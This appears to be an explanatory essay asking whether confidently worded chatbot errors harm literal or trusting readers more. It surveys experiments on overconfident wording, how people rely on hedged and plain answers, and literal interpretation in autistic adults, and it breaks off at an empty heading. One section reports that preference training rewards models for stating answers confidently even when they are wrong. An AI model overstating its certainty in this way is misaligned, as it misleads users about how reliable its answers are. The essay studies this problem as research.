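# Do confident AI errors do more harm to people who take statements literally?

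## The claim and the terms it depends on

Chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes answer questions incorrectly, and the wording seldom reveals the error because they usually state mistakes as fluently and confidently as facts. One worry is that this does the most harm to people who take statements at face value or readily believe what they read. The worry extends to some autistic and other neurodivergent people (people whose minds work differently from the majority's).

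In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, and made half of the answers wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but some participants saw the wrong answer, Asian elephants, the subject of a better-known study from 2006. Stated flatly, the wrong answer would be "Asian elephants were the first non-primate animals to recognise themselves in a mirror." One reader might tick "Asian elephants" and move on, while another might search online, find the dolphin study and tick "bottlenose dolphins".

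Sixty-three participants consulted no source outside AI tools on any of the six questions, while 82 consulted an outside source on all six. When the researchers asked how they had decided, one participant wrote "I kind of blindly trust it" and another wrote "I don't think AI or chatbots are trustworthy".

Those two remarks are about trust. A third person might instead accept the sentence about elephants because it doesn't contain "probably", so there seems to be nothing to doubt. The claim at issue is that confident errors lead both literal readers and trusting readers to act on wrong answers more often than other people do, and to lose more as a result.

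No study appears to have directly tested the whole claim that confident AI errors do more harm to people who take statements literally. The closest published statement of it is in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT and autism. The researchers argue that ChatGPT tends to go along with whatever a user suggests, and that this turns speculation into authoritative fact for users "prone to literal interpretation". This is their interpretation of the posts, and they did not measure how literally anyone reads. Some of the autistic users in the same collection warned others off ChatGPT, and one wrote that "ChatGPT is not a good source of information".

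### How a sentence carries certainty

A *confident assertion* is a statement that signals certainty, either with a phrase ("It's definitely Asian elephants") or by carrying no sign of doubt ("It's Asian elephants"). Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people hear plain statements from a language model as confident rather than neutral.

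A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers the speaker's stated commitment, such as "I think" in "I think it's Asian elephants." Hedges vary in strength. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had people sort a model's answers into three levels of certainty, with "I think" at the weak end, "It is most likely" in the middle and "I am 100% sure it is" at the top. Agreement among the English-speaking sorters was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So even readers paying close attention to a phrase can differ over how much certainty it expresses.

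*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. If a system gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence and about ninety are correct, it is well calibrated. If only sixty are correct, it shows *overconfidence*, meaning that its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. Older research on automation uses "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust in a machine matches what the machine can do. A system could be well calibrated in the first sense and still have users who trust it far too little.

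*Discounting* means giving a statement or a hedge less weight than its words claim, because of what one knows about how the speaker talks. If a friend says they are "definitely" coming to every party but turns up to half of them, people learn to hear that friend's "definitely" as "maybe". Discounting a confident assertion makes a listener more careful, but discounting a hedge makes them less careful. Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual participants more often disregarded expressions of doubt and relied on the answer when the expressions were in Japanese, a language in which speakers hedge routinely, than when the same expressions were in English.

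*Literal interpretation* means taking a sentence to mean what its words say, with little adjustment. A literal reader could therefore be worse off than others when an AI says "definitely" without good grounds, and better off than others when it says "I think" to express real uncertainty.

### Trust, reliance and two opposite errors

Trust is an attitude, while *reliance* is a behaviour. The distinction goes back to the study of autopilots and industrial controls. In that field, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Relying on a chatbot means acting on its answer without checking it, as the first elephant reader did.

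Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a tired student with ten minutes left may think poorly of a chatbot and still copy its answer.

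*Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) cites a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which two thirds said they used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. At least one respondent in six was therefore a regular user who was not willing to trust it. Regular use doesn't always mean reliance, since a regular user might check everything, but the gap is a reason not to infer behaviour from an attitude scale.

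Reliance is also harder to observe than agreement. A participant who already believed that elephants came first and ticks "Asian elephants" has agreed with the chatbot without relying on it, so counting agreement alone does not separate the two. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that some researchers therefore ask for a person's own answer first, then show the AI's, and count how often people switch.

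*Over-reliance* is relying on an answer that is wrong. *Under-reliance* is rejecting an answer that is right, as when someone sees "bottlenose dolphins" on the screen and picks another option because a chatbot suggested it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied both errors in teams that could consult two AI systems while answering questions. The teams failed to use correct help in 3.9% of the cases where it would have saved them from a wrong answer. When they had started with a correct answer, they abandoned it for an incorrect AI one 1.7% of the time. These percentages have different bases, so they do not show that one error was twice as frequent as the other. The rate at which AI misled the teams rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

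A trust questionnaire cannot show whether someone is making these errors or using good judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that compared people's decisions with the correctness of the advice. It points out that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well on both trust and results without distinguishing good advice from bad. Reliance should instead be judged by whether the person accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. Making people more cautious about every answer alike will prevent some over-reliance but add some under-reliance. Whether that helps overall depends on how often the system is right and how much harm each kind of error does.

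### Why "literal" and "trusting" are different properties

*Trust propensity* is a person's general readiness to believe a source before having evidence about it, as when someone follows a stranger's directions without questioning them. Jaidka and Cai distinguish this stable trait from trust that depends on the situation and trust that people acquire by using a particular system. The participant who blindly trusted ChatGPT gave daily use as the reason, which sounds more like acquired trust than a general disposition.

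Someone who reads a chatbot's statement that "Asian elephants were the first" judges how much certainty the sentence expresses and how far to believe its source. Literal interpretation affects the first judgement, and trust affects the second. A literal reader may take the sentence as a claim of complete certainty but consider chatbots unreliable and immediately check it with a search. A trusting reader may be very good at recognising implied meaning, such as the salesmanship in a "definitely" or the doubt behind a polite "perhaps", and still believe that the chatbot is usually right.

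When someone accepts a wrong answer, an observer can't tell from that alone whether they took the wording literally or trusted the source. Varying the wording would help to distinguish the two. If people see the same error once as a flat statement and once with "I think" in front, a literal reader who doesn't distrust the source should rely on the hedged version much less, while a strongly trusting reader might accept both. To show which trait is responsible, a study would have to measure literal reading and trust in the same people.

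The word *neurodivergent* does not identify people who take statements literally either. It covers autistic people, people with ADHD and dyslexic people, who may have little else in common. Dyslexia affects the reading and spelling of words, ADHD affects attention and impulse control, and neither implies literal interpretation or a trusting nature. Even results about autistic people should be generalized with care, because the great majority of autism research has used samples without significant cognitive disability, according to the review *Communication in Autistic Adults*.

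### Five premises and a recommendation

With these terms in place, the claim comes apart into five premises:

1. AI systems overstate their certainty.
2. The wording of an answer changes what people do with it.
3. Literal readers correct for overstatement less than other readers do.
4. Some people also trust more readily, and rely more for that reason.
5. Heavier reliance on wrong answers produces greater loss.

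Any one of these five claims could be false while the other four are true. For example, Rathi and colleagues found evidence of overstatement in GPT-4o, where about 15% of the most strongly worded answers were wrong. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a later system might express its certainty accurately. People who took that system's statements literally would then suffer no extra harm.

Phrasing may also matter less than people's habits. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether someone checked an answer depended overwhelmingly on the person and hardly at all on the question. However, the researchers did not vary how certain the chatbot sounded, so their result does not rule out an effect of wording.

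The premise about literal readers assumes that other readers handle confident errors better, which may not be true. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. If nearly everyone takes a chatbot's plain statements as settled, literal readers suffer no extra harm, and the remedy should be for everyone. Ready trust may not extend to software, even in a person who trusts neighbours and doctors.

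The harm from relying on a wrong answer depends on what is at stake. A wrong answer about elephants cost a participant a ten-pence bonus. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a much worse case, in which a community health worker may give the wrong dose if she acts on an incorrect answer. If she rejects a correct one, she only falls back on her training and the usual standard of care. Somebody who relies heavily on an AI also benefits from every right answer, so more over-reliance does not by itself mean a worse result overall.

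A chatbot's confident error can harm people because they take its wording literally or because they trust it readily. Evidence against one explanation doesn't rule out the other. The second hardly depends on wording, because a person who readily trusts the chatbot may believe its answer however it is phrased.

People who make the claim may also recommend *adaptive hedging*, in which the AI changes how it expresses uncertainty depending on who is reading. A literal reader might get "I am not sure about this; check it before you use it" where another reader gets "It's probably elephants". The recommendation is a normative claim, about what should happen, and the five premises do not establish it even if they are all true. Better calibration for all users might remove the harm more simply. Adaptive hedging also requires the system to know or guess something personal about the reader, and a wrong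 guess could lead a careful person to under-rely on the AI.

Rathi and colleagues lend the idea some support, since they expect that wording will need to be adapted to differences such as age and gender as well as language, although they tested only language. Lee and See cite older research that gives a reason for caution. In that research, computers that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while those that used phrases like "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. People accepted software more readily when its manner resembled their own. Matching a user's manner therefore increases acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones, unless the wording also reflects how likely the answer is to be correct.

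## How AI systems word their confidence and how people respond

Confident wording can mislead a literal reader only if it often comes with wrong answers and people act on it. Researchers have measured both, mostly with models from 2023 and 2024.

### How often strongly worded answers are wrong

Rathi and colleagues tested three models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models the same 7,494 questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, all taken from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects. Each prompt began with ten sample answers, half certain ("I have no doubt that it is C") and half doubtful ("It might be B"), to get the models to express confidence or doubt about their own answers in the same style.

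The researchers then calculated an *overconfidence rate*, the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong, or P(wrong | strong). GPT-4o's rate averaged 15% across the five languages, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The rate was 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one.

Someone who says "I am 100% sure" should almost never be wrong, but GPT-4o was wrong about 11% of the time when it used wording that strong in English. The wording was still slightly informative, because GPT-4o got about 19% of the English questions wrong overall. The Llama models were roughly as accurate whatever wording they used, so paying close attention to their hedges would not have helped a reader.

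These rates cover only answers in which the model commented on its confidence. GPT-4o did so in only 29% of its English answers, even though the prompt gave it ten examples to follow. Ordinary users don't supply such examples, and they mostly see plain statements. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 MMLU questions to nine models from 2023. When the prompt didn't ask about confidence, only about 5% of the answers expressed certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked about confidence or told the model to reason step by step, the models used emphatic phrases in 20% of their answers and hedges in 14%. Of the emphatic answers, 47% were wrong.

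The drop from 47% to 15% does not prove that models have learned to word their confidence better. The two studies used different questions and prompts. The rate also tends to fall as models make fewer mistakes, even if they word the remaining mistakes as confidently as before. A model that put "definitely" in front of every answer and got 97% of them right would have an overconfidence rate of only 3%, although the word would not help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

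### What is known about models from 2026

GPT-4o is now two and a half years old, and no published study appears to have calculated the same rate for a leading 2026 model, though two papers from this year come close to doing so.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared two kinds of confidence in 23 open models, including versions of Qwen3.5. Internal confidence was the probability that a model assigned to the option it chose. The other kind was the confidence that its wording conveyed, estimated from the probability ranges that native speakers had attached to similar phrases. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities matched accuracy better than the wording did, so the models lost some calibration when they put their confidence into words. English did best of the seven languages, although its lead over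 French was not statistically reliable.

The models were sometimes underconfident as well as overconfident. On questions with four options, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time, they gave some answers with a stated confidence below 25%. Larger models were better calibrated, which is a reason to expect somewhat better calibration from the big commercial chatbots. But the study tested none of the leading commercial systems, and its largest model had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

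Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, a large commercial model. They gave the models a forecast, such as the chance of a flood, and asked them to describe it with one of seven phrases that ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A model lost marks when it chose a stronger phrase for the lower of two probabilities. The models generally chose the same phrase each time they saw the same forecast, but their choices often broke the order of the probabilities. This happened even when the researchers supplied the exact probability, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words and not just doing the arithmetic. However, the models were describing somebody else's forecast, so the test does not measure how they word their own mistakes.

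There is good evidence that the AI models of 2023 and 2024 overstated their certainty, but it is only a reasonable guess that the chatbots most people use now do the same.

### Why training favours confident wording

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people mark down answers that express doubt, the chatbot will learn to leave doubt out.

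Zhou and colleagues found signs at each step that preference training discourages hedging. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the versions without preference training hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the versions with it used emphatic phrases more often. The researchers also scored sample openings with an openly available reward model. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train that reward model, people chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

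The raters slightly preferred plain answers to emphatic ones, and they disliked answers that expressed doubt. This fits with what users see, since chatbots seldom say "I'm certain" and simply state things.

Later training doesn't always make models word their confidence less accurately. Terranova and colleagues tested open models with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). The tuned versions had less accurate internal probabilities, but their stated confidence was better calibrated.

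### How people respond to plain, emphatic and hedged answers

Rathi and colleagues tested whether an AI's wording changes what people do. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?" Under each question they saw only the opening words of an AI's response, such as "It is most likely", without the answer itself. They then chose between using the response and looking the answer up later.

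People relied on strongly worded openings about two thirds of the time. The researchers multiplied that figure by GPT-4o's overconfidence rate to estimate how often people who see a strongly worded answer would rely on a wrong one. They left Mandarin out of this part because the models produced too few hedges in that language.

| Language | Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Strongly worded openings people relied on | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
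|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 12% |
| Mandarin | 18% | not tested | not tested |

The multiplication assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That had to be true in the experiment, but people who can see the whole answer will sometimes notice that a wrong one looks odd. The estimates may also be too low, because participants didn't actually have to look anything up, so caution took less effort than it does in ordinary life.

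The clearest published figures suggest that people rely about equally on plain answers ("The answer is...") and emphatic ones, so Rathi and colleagues may overstate the difference when they remark that people rely on plain answers even more. Zhou and colleagues gave a similar task to 25 people in the United States, who relied on emphatic openings 89% of the time, plain ones 86% and hedged ones about 10%. With so few people, a gap of three percentage points means little. In a follow-up, *REL-A.I.* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues left out plain statements because people so rarely override them. They found that people relied on emphatic openings from one AI agent 95% of the time and on hedged openings from another 10% of the time.

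People respond to "It's Nouakchott" much as they do to "I'm certain it's Nouakchott", because they treat the lack of a hedge as a sign of certainty. Since chatbots produce plain answers most of the time, training them to avoid words like "definitely" would do little to reduce over-reliance. Adding a hedge has a much larger effect, at least when the wording is the only clue a person has.

### Whether people learn to discount confident wording

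People might take "I'm sure" at face value at first and then learn not to. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a 50-round game. In each round, players saw a full answer, chose whether to rely on it and then found out whether it was right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing if they chose to look it up instead.

One group of 25 played with an AI whose wording was always a reliable guide to whether its answers were right. After about 20 rounds, these players relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and 1% of the hedged ones. For a second group, the AI gave five wrong answers in emphatic wording during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on them 73% of the time. The AI's wording was reliable for the remaining 30 rounds, but this group made the right choice in only 86% of them. A third group, which began with five right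 answers in hedged wording, recovered almost completely and made the right choice in 98% of the later rounds.

In this game, a few rounds of overconfident wording did lasting damage to people's scores, while needless hedging did not. The damage extended to hedged answers, which the second group relied on slightly more often than people had in the task without feedback, even though every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, so less attentive users may well do worse. Players also learned the truth after every round, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may never find out that the answer was wrong, and so never learn to discount its tone.

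How much people rely on a phrase also depends on its context. In one of the *REL-A.I.* experiments, 50 people interacted with two AI agents that used the same moderately confident phrases, but one agent was otherwise emphatic and the other hesitant. People relied on "I'm pretty sure it's..." 20% more often when it came from the hesitant agent, presumably because it sounded confident compared with that agent's other answers. In other experiments in the series, people relied on emphatic answers 90% of the time for mathematics questions and 83% of the time for law questions, and opening with "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by about 3%.

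### The calibration gap and the effect of longer explanations

Real chatbot answers usually include reasons. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States questions with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (a Google model) or GPT-4o. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence and with how often the model was right.

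They measured the mismatch with the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, you sort the estimates into bands, such as 80 to 100%, and take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each band. Then you average the differences, giving more weight to bands that contain more estimates:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of estimates in band b and N is the total. If people rate the answers in a band as 90% likely to be right on average, and 60% of them are right, the gap for that band is 30 percentage points. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's overall error was about 29 points, and it was almost the same whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from overestimating the model. The model's internal confidence was much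 closer to its real accuracy, and the researchers call the difference between people's confidence and the model's the *calibration gap*.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only about 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

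A second experiment varied both the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase of confidence. People's confidence rose with each increase in strength of wording or length, but the long explanations didn't make them any better at judging which answers were right. A longer explanation can therefore make an AI seem more certain even without confident wording.

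Steyvers and colleagues tentatively suggest that these texts persuade so well because a model writes word by word, and once it has given an answer, the most likely next words are ones that support it.

The most encouraging result came from matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. Different people had seen answers to the same question worded with different levels of certainty. Afterwards, the researchers selected only the judgements where the wording matched, with "I am not sure" for low internal confidence and "I am sure" for high. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and nobody in the experiment used a system that consistently worded its answers this way.

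Although matched wording improved participants' judgement, it didn't improve their scores in the multiple-choice experiments, where they also had to answer the questions themselves. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone who doesn't have a better one. Participants agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

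### Hedges in medical answers and in a word game

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. Another saw a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") on half of the answers, and the third saw an impersonal one ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...") on half. The fourth group had no AI.

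Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the AI's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right. A follow-up analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were smaller and not statistically significant.

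In this experiment, hedges appeared in right and wrong answers alike, so they didn't show people which answers were wrong. They still helped by making people more careful, which was bound to be useful with a search engine that was wrong half of the time. Hedges like these would help much less with an accurate search engine.

In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 participants played Codenames, a word-association game, with advice from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate.

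This seems to conflict with the geography experiments, where people relied more on the AI when it sounded more certain. The tasks may explain some of the difference. A question about a capital city has one right answer, while a clue in a word game can point to several reasonable guesses, so advice that sounds certain may seem less believable. People's trust and satisfaction also may not rise and fall with their reliance. Xu and colleagues' result also points to a risk of hedging. If moderate doubt raises trust even when the advice is poor, a hedge can make an unreliable source more convincing.

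Together, the experiments are strong evidence that wording changes what people do, but the size of the effect varies widely. It is very large when people see only "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure, maybe", and smaller when they have a full answer to read and other sources to check.

### Differences that an average can hide

Nearly all of these figures are group averages, but the claim about literal readers is about differences between people within those groups. The 66% reliance on strongly worded English openings could mean that every participant relied on about two thirds of them, or that about two thirds of participants relied on all of them and the rest on none.

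Moderately confident phrases divide people. In the task that Zhou and colleagues gave to 25 people, 13 relied on "I'm pretty sure it's..." and 12 chose to look the answer up. For "I think it's...", 11 relied on it and 14 looked the answer up. People disagreed much less about emphatic phrases, with 24 of the 25 relying on "I am certain it's...". When almost everyone already relies on a phrase, literal readers can't rely on it much more than other people do. Any difference between the two groups may be easier to find with moderate wording, or among people who have had a chance to learn that the AI exaggerates.

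Terranova and colleagues found similar disagreement when they asked people what range of probabilities a phrase suggested. For some phrases, two people gave ranges that didn't overlap.

Researchers often treat differences in how people interpret expressions of confidence as noise. *REL-A.I.* cites older work showing that each person interprets these expressions fairly consistently but that people differ greatly from one another. To keep those differences from obscuring the results, every participant dealt with more than one AI agent, and the analysis compared each person's reliance across agents. That is a sensible way to study the effects of greetings or subject matter, but it cancels out the differences between people that the claim about literal readers depends on.

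## Literal interpretation and what it does to confident and hedged sentences

None of these experiments on AI wording measured how literally the participants read. Research on language offers some indirect evidence, mostly from studies of autistic people. But "literal" has more than one meaning in that research, and these lead to different predictions about a chatbot's errors.

### What the words mean and what the speaker implies

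Suppose you ask a friend whether he heard what the police said, and he replies, "There were lots of trains going past." He mentions only trains, but you infer that he didn't hear the police because you assume his reply relates to your question. The philosopher Paul Grice called this an *implicature*, something a speaker communicates without saying it. He argued that implicatures arise because people expect each other to cooperate in conversation by being truthful, relevant and as informative as the situation requires.

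How certain a speaker sounds depends on this kind of reasoning more than it seems to. "The capital is Nouakchott" is a statement about a city and contains no information about how sure the speaker is. People hear it as confident because they assume that someone with doubts would have mentioned them. Similarly, a hedge such as "It may be Nouakchott" is literally true even when the speaker knows that it is Nouakchott. It sounds doubtful because a speaker who was certain would normally have chosen stronger words.

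Pijnacker, Hagoort and colleagues (2008), in *Pragmatic Inferences in High-Functioning Adults with Autism and Asperger Syndrome*, describe words like "may" as points on a scale. "May" is weaker than "should" and "must", just as "some" is weaker than "many" and "all". A speaker who chooses the weaker word usually implies that the stronger one doesn't apply, which linguists call a *scalar implicature*.

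Where certainty is concerned, literal interpretation means giving a confident or hedged sentence its usual force and discounting it little or not at all. A literal reader in this sense understands that "may" signals doubt and that a flat statement signals confidence, but doesn't adjust for the speaker by thinking "chatbots always sound like this" or "she's only saying 'maybe' to be polite". People who worry about confident errors have this reader in mind. A reader who took in only the strict meaning of the words would find no doubt in "It may be Nouakchott" and no certainty in "It's Nouakchott". The main danger for that reader would be missing the warning in a hedge.

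### Why a test of metaphor is not a test of certainty

People often say that someone "takes things literally" when that person has trouble with metaphor, irony or hints, but each of these requires something different from the listener. The linguists van Tiel and Kissine give the example "My sister is an angel", which is so plainly false of a human being that the listener looks for another meaning. An idiom such as "spill the beans" requires less work, because a person can memorise its meaning.

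Irony requires more, because the listener has to work out what the speaker knows and expects. When someone says "What a wonderful day" in the rain, the listener has to realise that the speaker knows the remark is false and expects the listener to know it too. If the speaker didn't expect that, the remark would be a lie. According to the review *Language in autism*, almost all scholars think that understanding irony requires reasoning about other people's minds.

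A chatbot's confident error has no hidden meaning, so readers who take "Asian elephants were the first" literally have understood it correctly. They still need to judge how often answers in that tone are right, which takes some knowledge of the chatbot's record. Someone who struggles with metaphors may know that record better than someone who loves poetry.

Studies of autistic people also suggest that these skills are separate. In *Comprehension of the Presupposition Trigger Ye "Also" by Mandarin-Speaking Preschoolers*, autistic children had difficulty with what "also" presupposes. ("Anna also has a dog" presupposes that somebody else has one.) But the same paper cites work in which autistic people inferred "not all" from "some" as well as others did. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos propose dividing such skills into "linguistic" and "social" ones, where only the social ones require reasoning about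 someone else's perspective.

People might not need to think about anybody's beliefs or intentions to discount what a chatbot says. They can learn from experience that, say, one in ten of its confident answers is wrong.

### What researchers know about autistic adults

*Communication in Autistic Adults*, a 2025 review by Ashley de Marchena and colleagues, reports that autistic adults do as well as or better than non-autistic adults of similar age, education or test performance at memorising new words and on vocabulary tests that don't depend on context. They tend to have more trouble extending a word to a new meaning, working out what someone has implied and drawing together a story's themes. De Marchena and colleagues connect these difficulties to a preference for literal interpretations.

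People who prefer literal interpretation can still learn to understand figurative language. One autistic person said they had "memorized so many idioms and metaphors that I can instantly translate them". The preference can also be an advantage in legal or technical writing, where precision matters.

General verbal ability is one of the best predictors of how well an autistic person understands metaphors, so some of the difficulty that looks specific to autism may be a wider difficulty with language. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Wilson and Bishop (2022), in *Stage 2 registered report*, cite two meta-analyses in which autistic people understood metaphors, proverbs and idioms less well than comparison groups matched on verbal ability.

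Autistic adults also vary widely in language ability. In studies that followed people from a childhood diagnosis, between 35% and 46% did not speak in phrases as adults. Among those with enough language to answer questions about themselves, 46% screened positive for a developmental language disorder. The autistic participants in experiments on implied meaning come mostly from the upper end of the range. About 70% of those in Wilson and Bishop's experiment had a degree or were studying for one, and those in Pijnacker and colleagues' study had an average verbal IQ of 117.

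Wilson and Bishop's experiment grew out of a surprising result in their earlier study. They had played short conversations to 66 autistic and 118 non-autistic adults and asked what the second speaker meant, with "yes", "no" and "don't know" as possible answers. Autistic participants had about six times the non-autistic group's odds of choosing "don't know" over the right answer. But when the researchers removed the "don't know" option, autistic participants mostly got those questions right. They could work out the implied meaning but were reluctant to commit to it.

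The new experiment, which included the exchange about the police and the trains, compared 102 autistic adults with 109 controls. Participants could answer "yes", "maybe yes", "maybe no" or "no". On average, the autistic group got 35.8 of 40 implied meanings right and the control group got 37.3. The autistic group gave a firm "yes" or "no" to an average of 18.7 questions, compared with 22.8 for the control group. The two groups did equally well on a grammar test.

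The average autistic participant misread only one or two more implied meanings than the average control participant, though a few autistic people misread many more. Autistic participants were also slightly less sure of their interpretations, whereas we might expect someone who takes everything at face value to be more sure. However, the test covered hints, and people who are cautious about hints may still readily accept plain statements.

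A third group, 49 adults with dyslexia or other reading difficulties, understood the implied meanings about as well as the controls but did slightly worse on grammar, the reverse of the autistic group's pattern. This gives no reason to expect dyslexic readers to be more literal than anyone else.

Autistic participants also reported more discomfort with uncertainty, averaging 33 on a questionnaire where the controls averaged 22. Across the whole sample, people with higher scores did somewhat worse at working out implied meanings. The experiment doesn't show whether someone who dislikes uncertainty would respond to a chatbot's "probably" by checking the answer or would prefer a source that never uses the word.

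Conversation might reveal more literal interpretation than a test does, because people have less time to think. Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, filmed interviews with autistic and non-autistic adults. The study's first author and a research assistant who didn't know the diagnoses each noted whether the person took a figure of speech literally. Only five of the 30 autistic adults and one of the 29 non-autistic adults did. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but with so few people the study could have missed a real one. The interviews also averaged only about two minutes, which left little opportunity for misunderstanding.

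### From "some" to "not all"

Scalar implicature tests more directly whether people stop at the strict meaning of words. Pijnacker and colleagues asked 28 autistic and 28 non-autistic Dutch-speaking adults to judge sentences such as "Some sparrows are birds" as true or false. The sentence is strictly true, so people who answer "true" are keeping to its literal meaning. Many people reject it because it suggests that not all sparrows are birds.

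The researchers expected autistic participants to give the literal answer more often than the control group, but the rates were 24% and 29%, which is not a significant difference. For sentences with "or", such as "Zebras have black or white stripes", the rates were 47% and 46%.

Answers differed within the autistic group. The 17 participants with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis then used for people whose early language had developed without delay, inferred "not all" from "some" more often than the controls did. The 11 with autistic disorder answered more literally than those with Asperger syndrome, but not significantly more literally than the controls. Among these 11, those with lower verbal IQs tended to be more literal (a correlation of −0.74). This fits with the role of verbal ability in understanding metaphor, but 11 people are too few to establish the link.

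Chevallier, Wilson, Happé and Noveck also found no difference when they showed autistic adolescents pictures of a frog and a flower and asked whether "There is a frog or a flower" was right. In *Pragmatic impairment is selective in autism*, Van Tiel and Kissine contrast such results with the standard diagnostic manual, which lists difficulty with unstated meanings as typical of autism. *The Understanding of Scalar Implicatures in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Schaeken, Van Haeren and Bambini, 2018) also concludes from earlier research that autistic adults have no real difficulty with this inference.

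Literal answers are common among non-autistic adults too. In an experiment by Ira Noveck, 41% of adults accepted "Some giraffes have long necks" as true. Bott and Noveck later found that adults gave more literal answers when they had less time. How literally people read therefore depends partly on circumstances, and people in a hurry may read a chatbot's answers more literally than usual.

Hochstein, Bale and Barner (2017), in *Scalar implicature in absence of epistemic reasoning*, point out a weakness in the sparrow and frog tests. The sentences appear without conversational context, so participants can judge them without considering what a speaker knows. In their experiment, 18 autistic adolescents had a speaker to think about.

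In one task, a toy bear took something from the table in front of two dolls, one of them blindfolded. Participants then heard a sentence such as "The bear took a cup or a plate" and had to decide which doll had said it. A speaker who had seen the bear would normally name the object, so the right choice was the blindfolded doll. The adolescents chose correctly 83% of the time, and their performance did not differ significantly from that of non-autistic adults.

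In another task, a toy farmer looked into two of three boxes, found strawberries in both and said, "Some of the boxes have strawberries." Participants had to confirm that he didn't know what was in the third box before continuing. They were then asked whether the third box held strawberries, and the correct answer was "I don't know." The autistic adolescents tended instead to take "some" to mean "not all", as if the farmer had looked in every box.

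The adolescents read more into the sentence than its words contained, so this was not literal interpretation in the strict sense. They could say what the speaker didn't know, but they didn't use that knowledge when they interpreted the sentence. Someone who knows that a chatbot often makes mistakes but still accepts a particular answer as settled would be making a similar error. That is closer to the worry about confident errors than anything in the research on metaphor. But the comparison group was adults, so the adolescents' age may explain some of the difference, and nobody has repeated the task with a chatbot in place of the farmer.

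### Words and tones that express certainty

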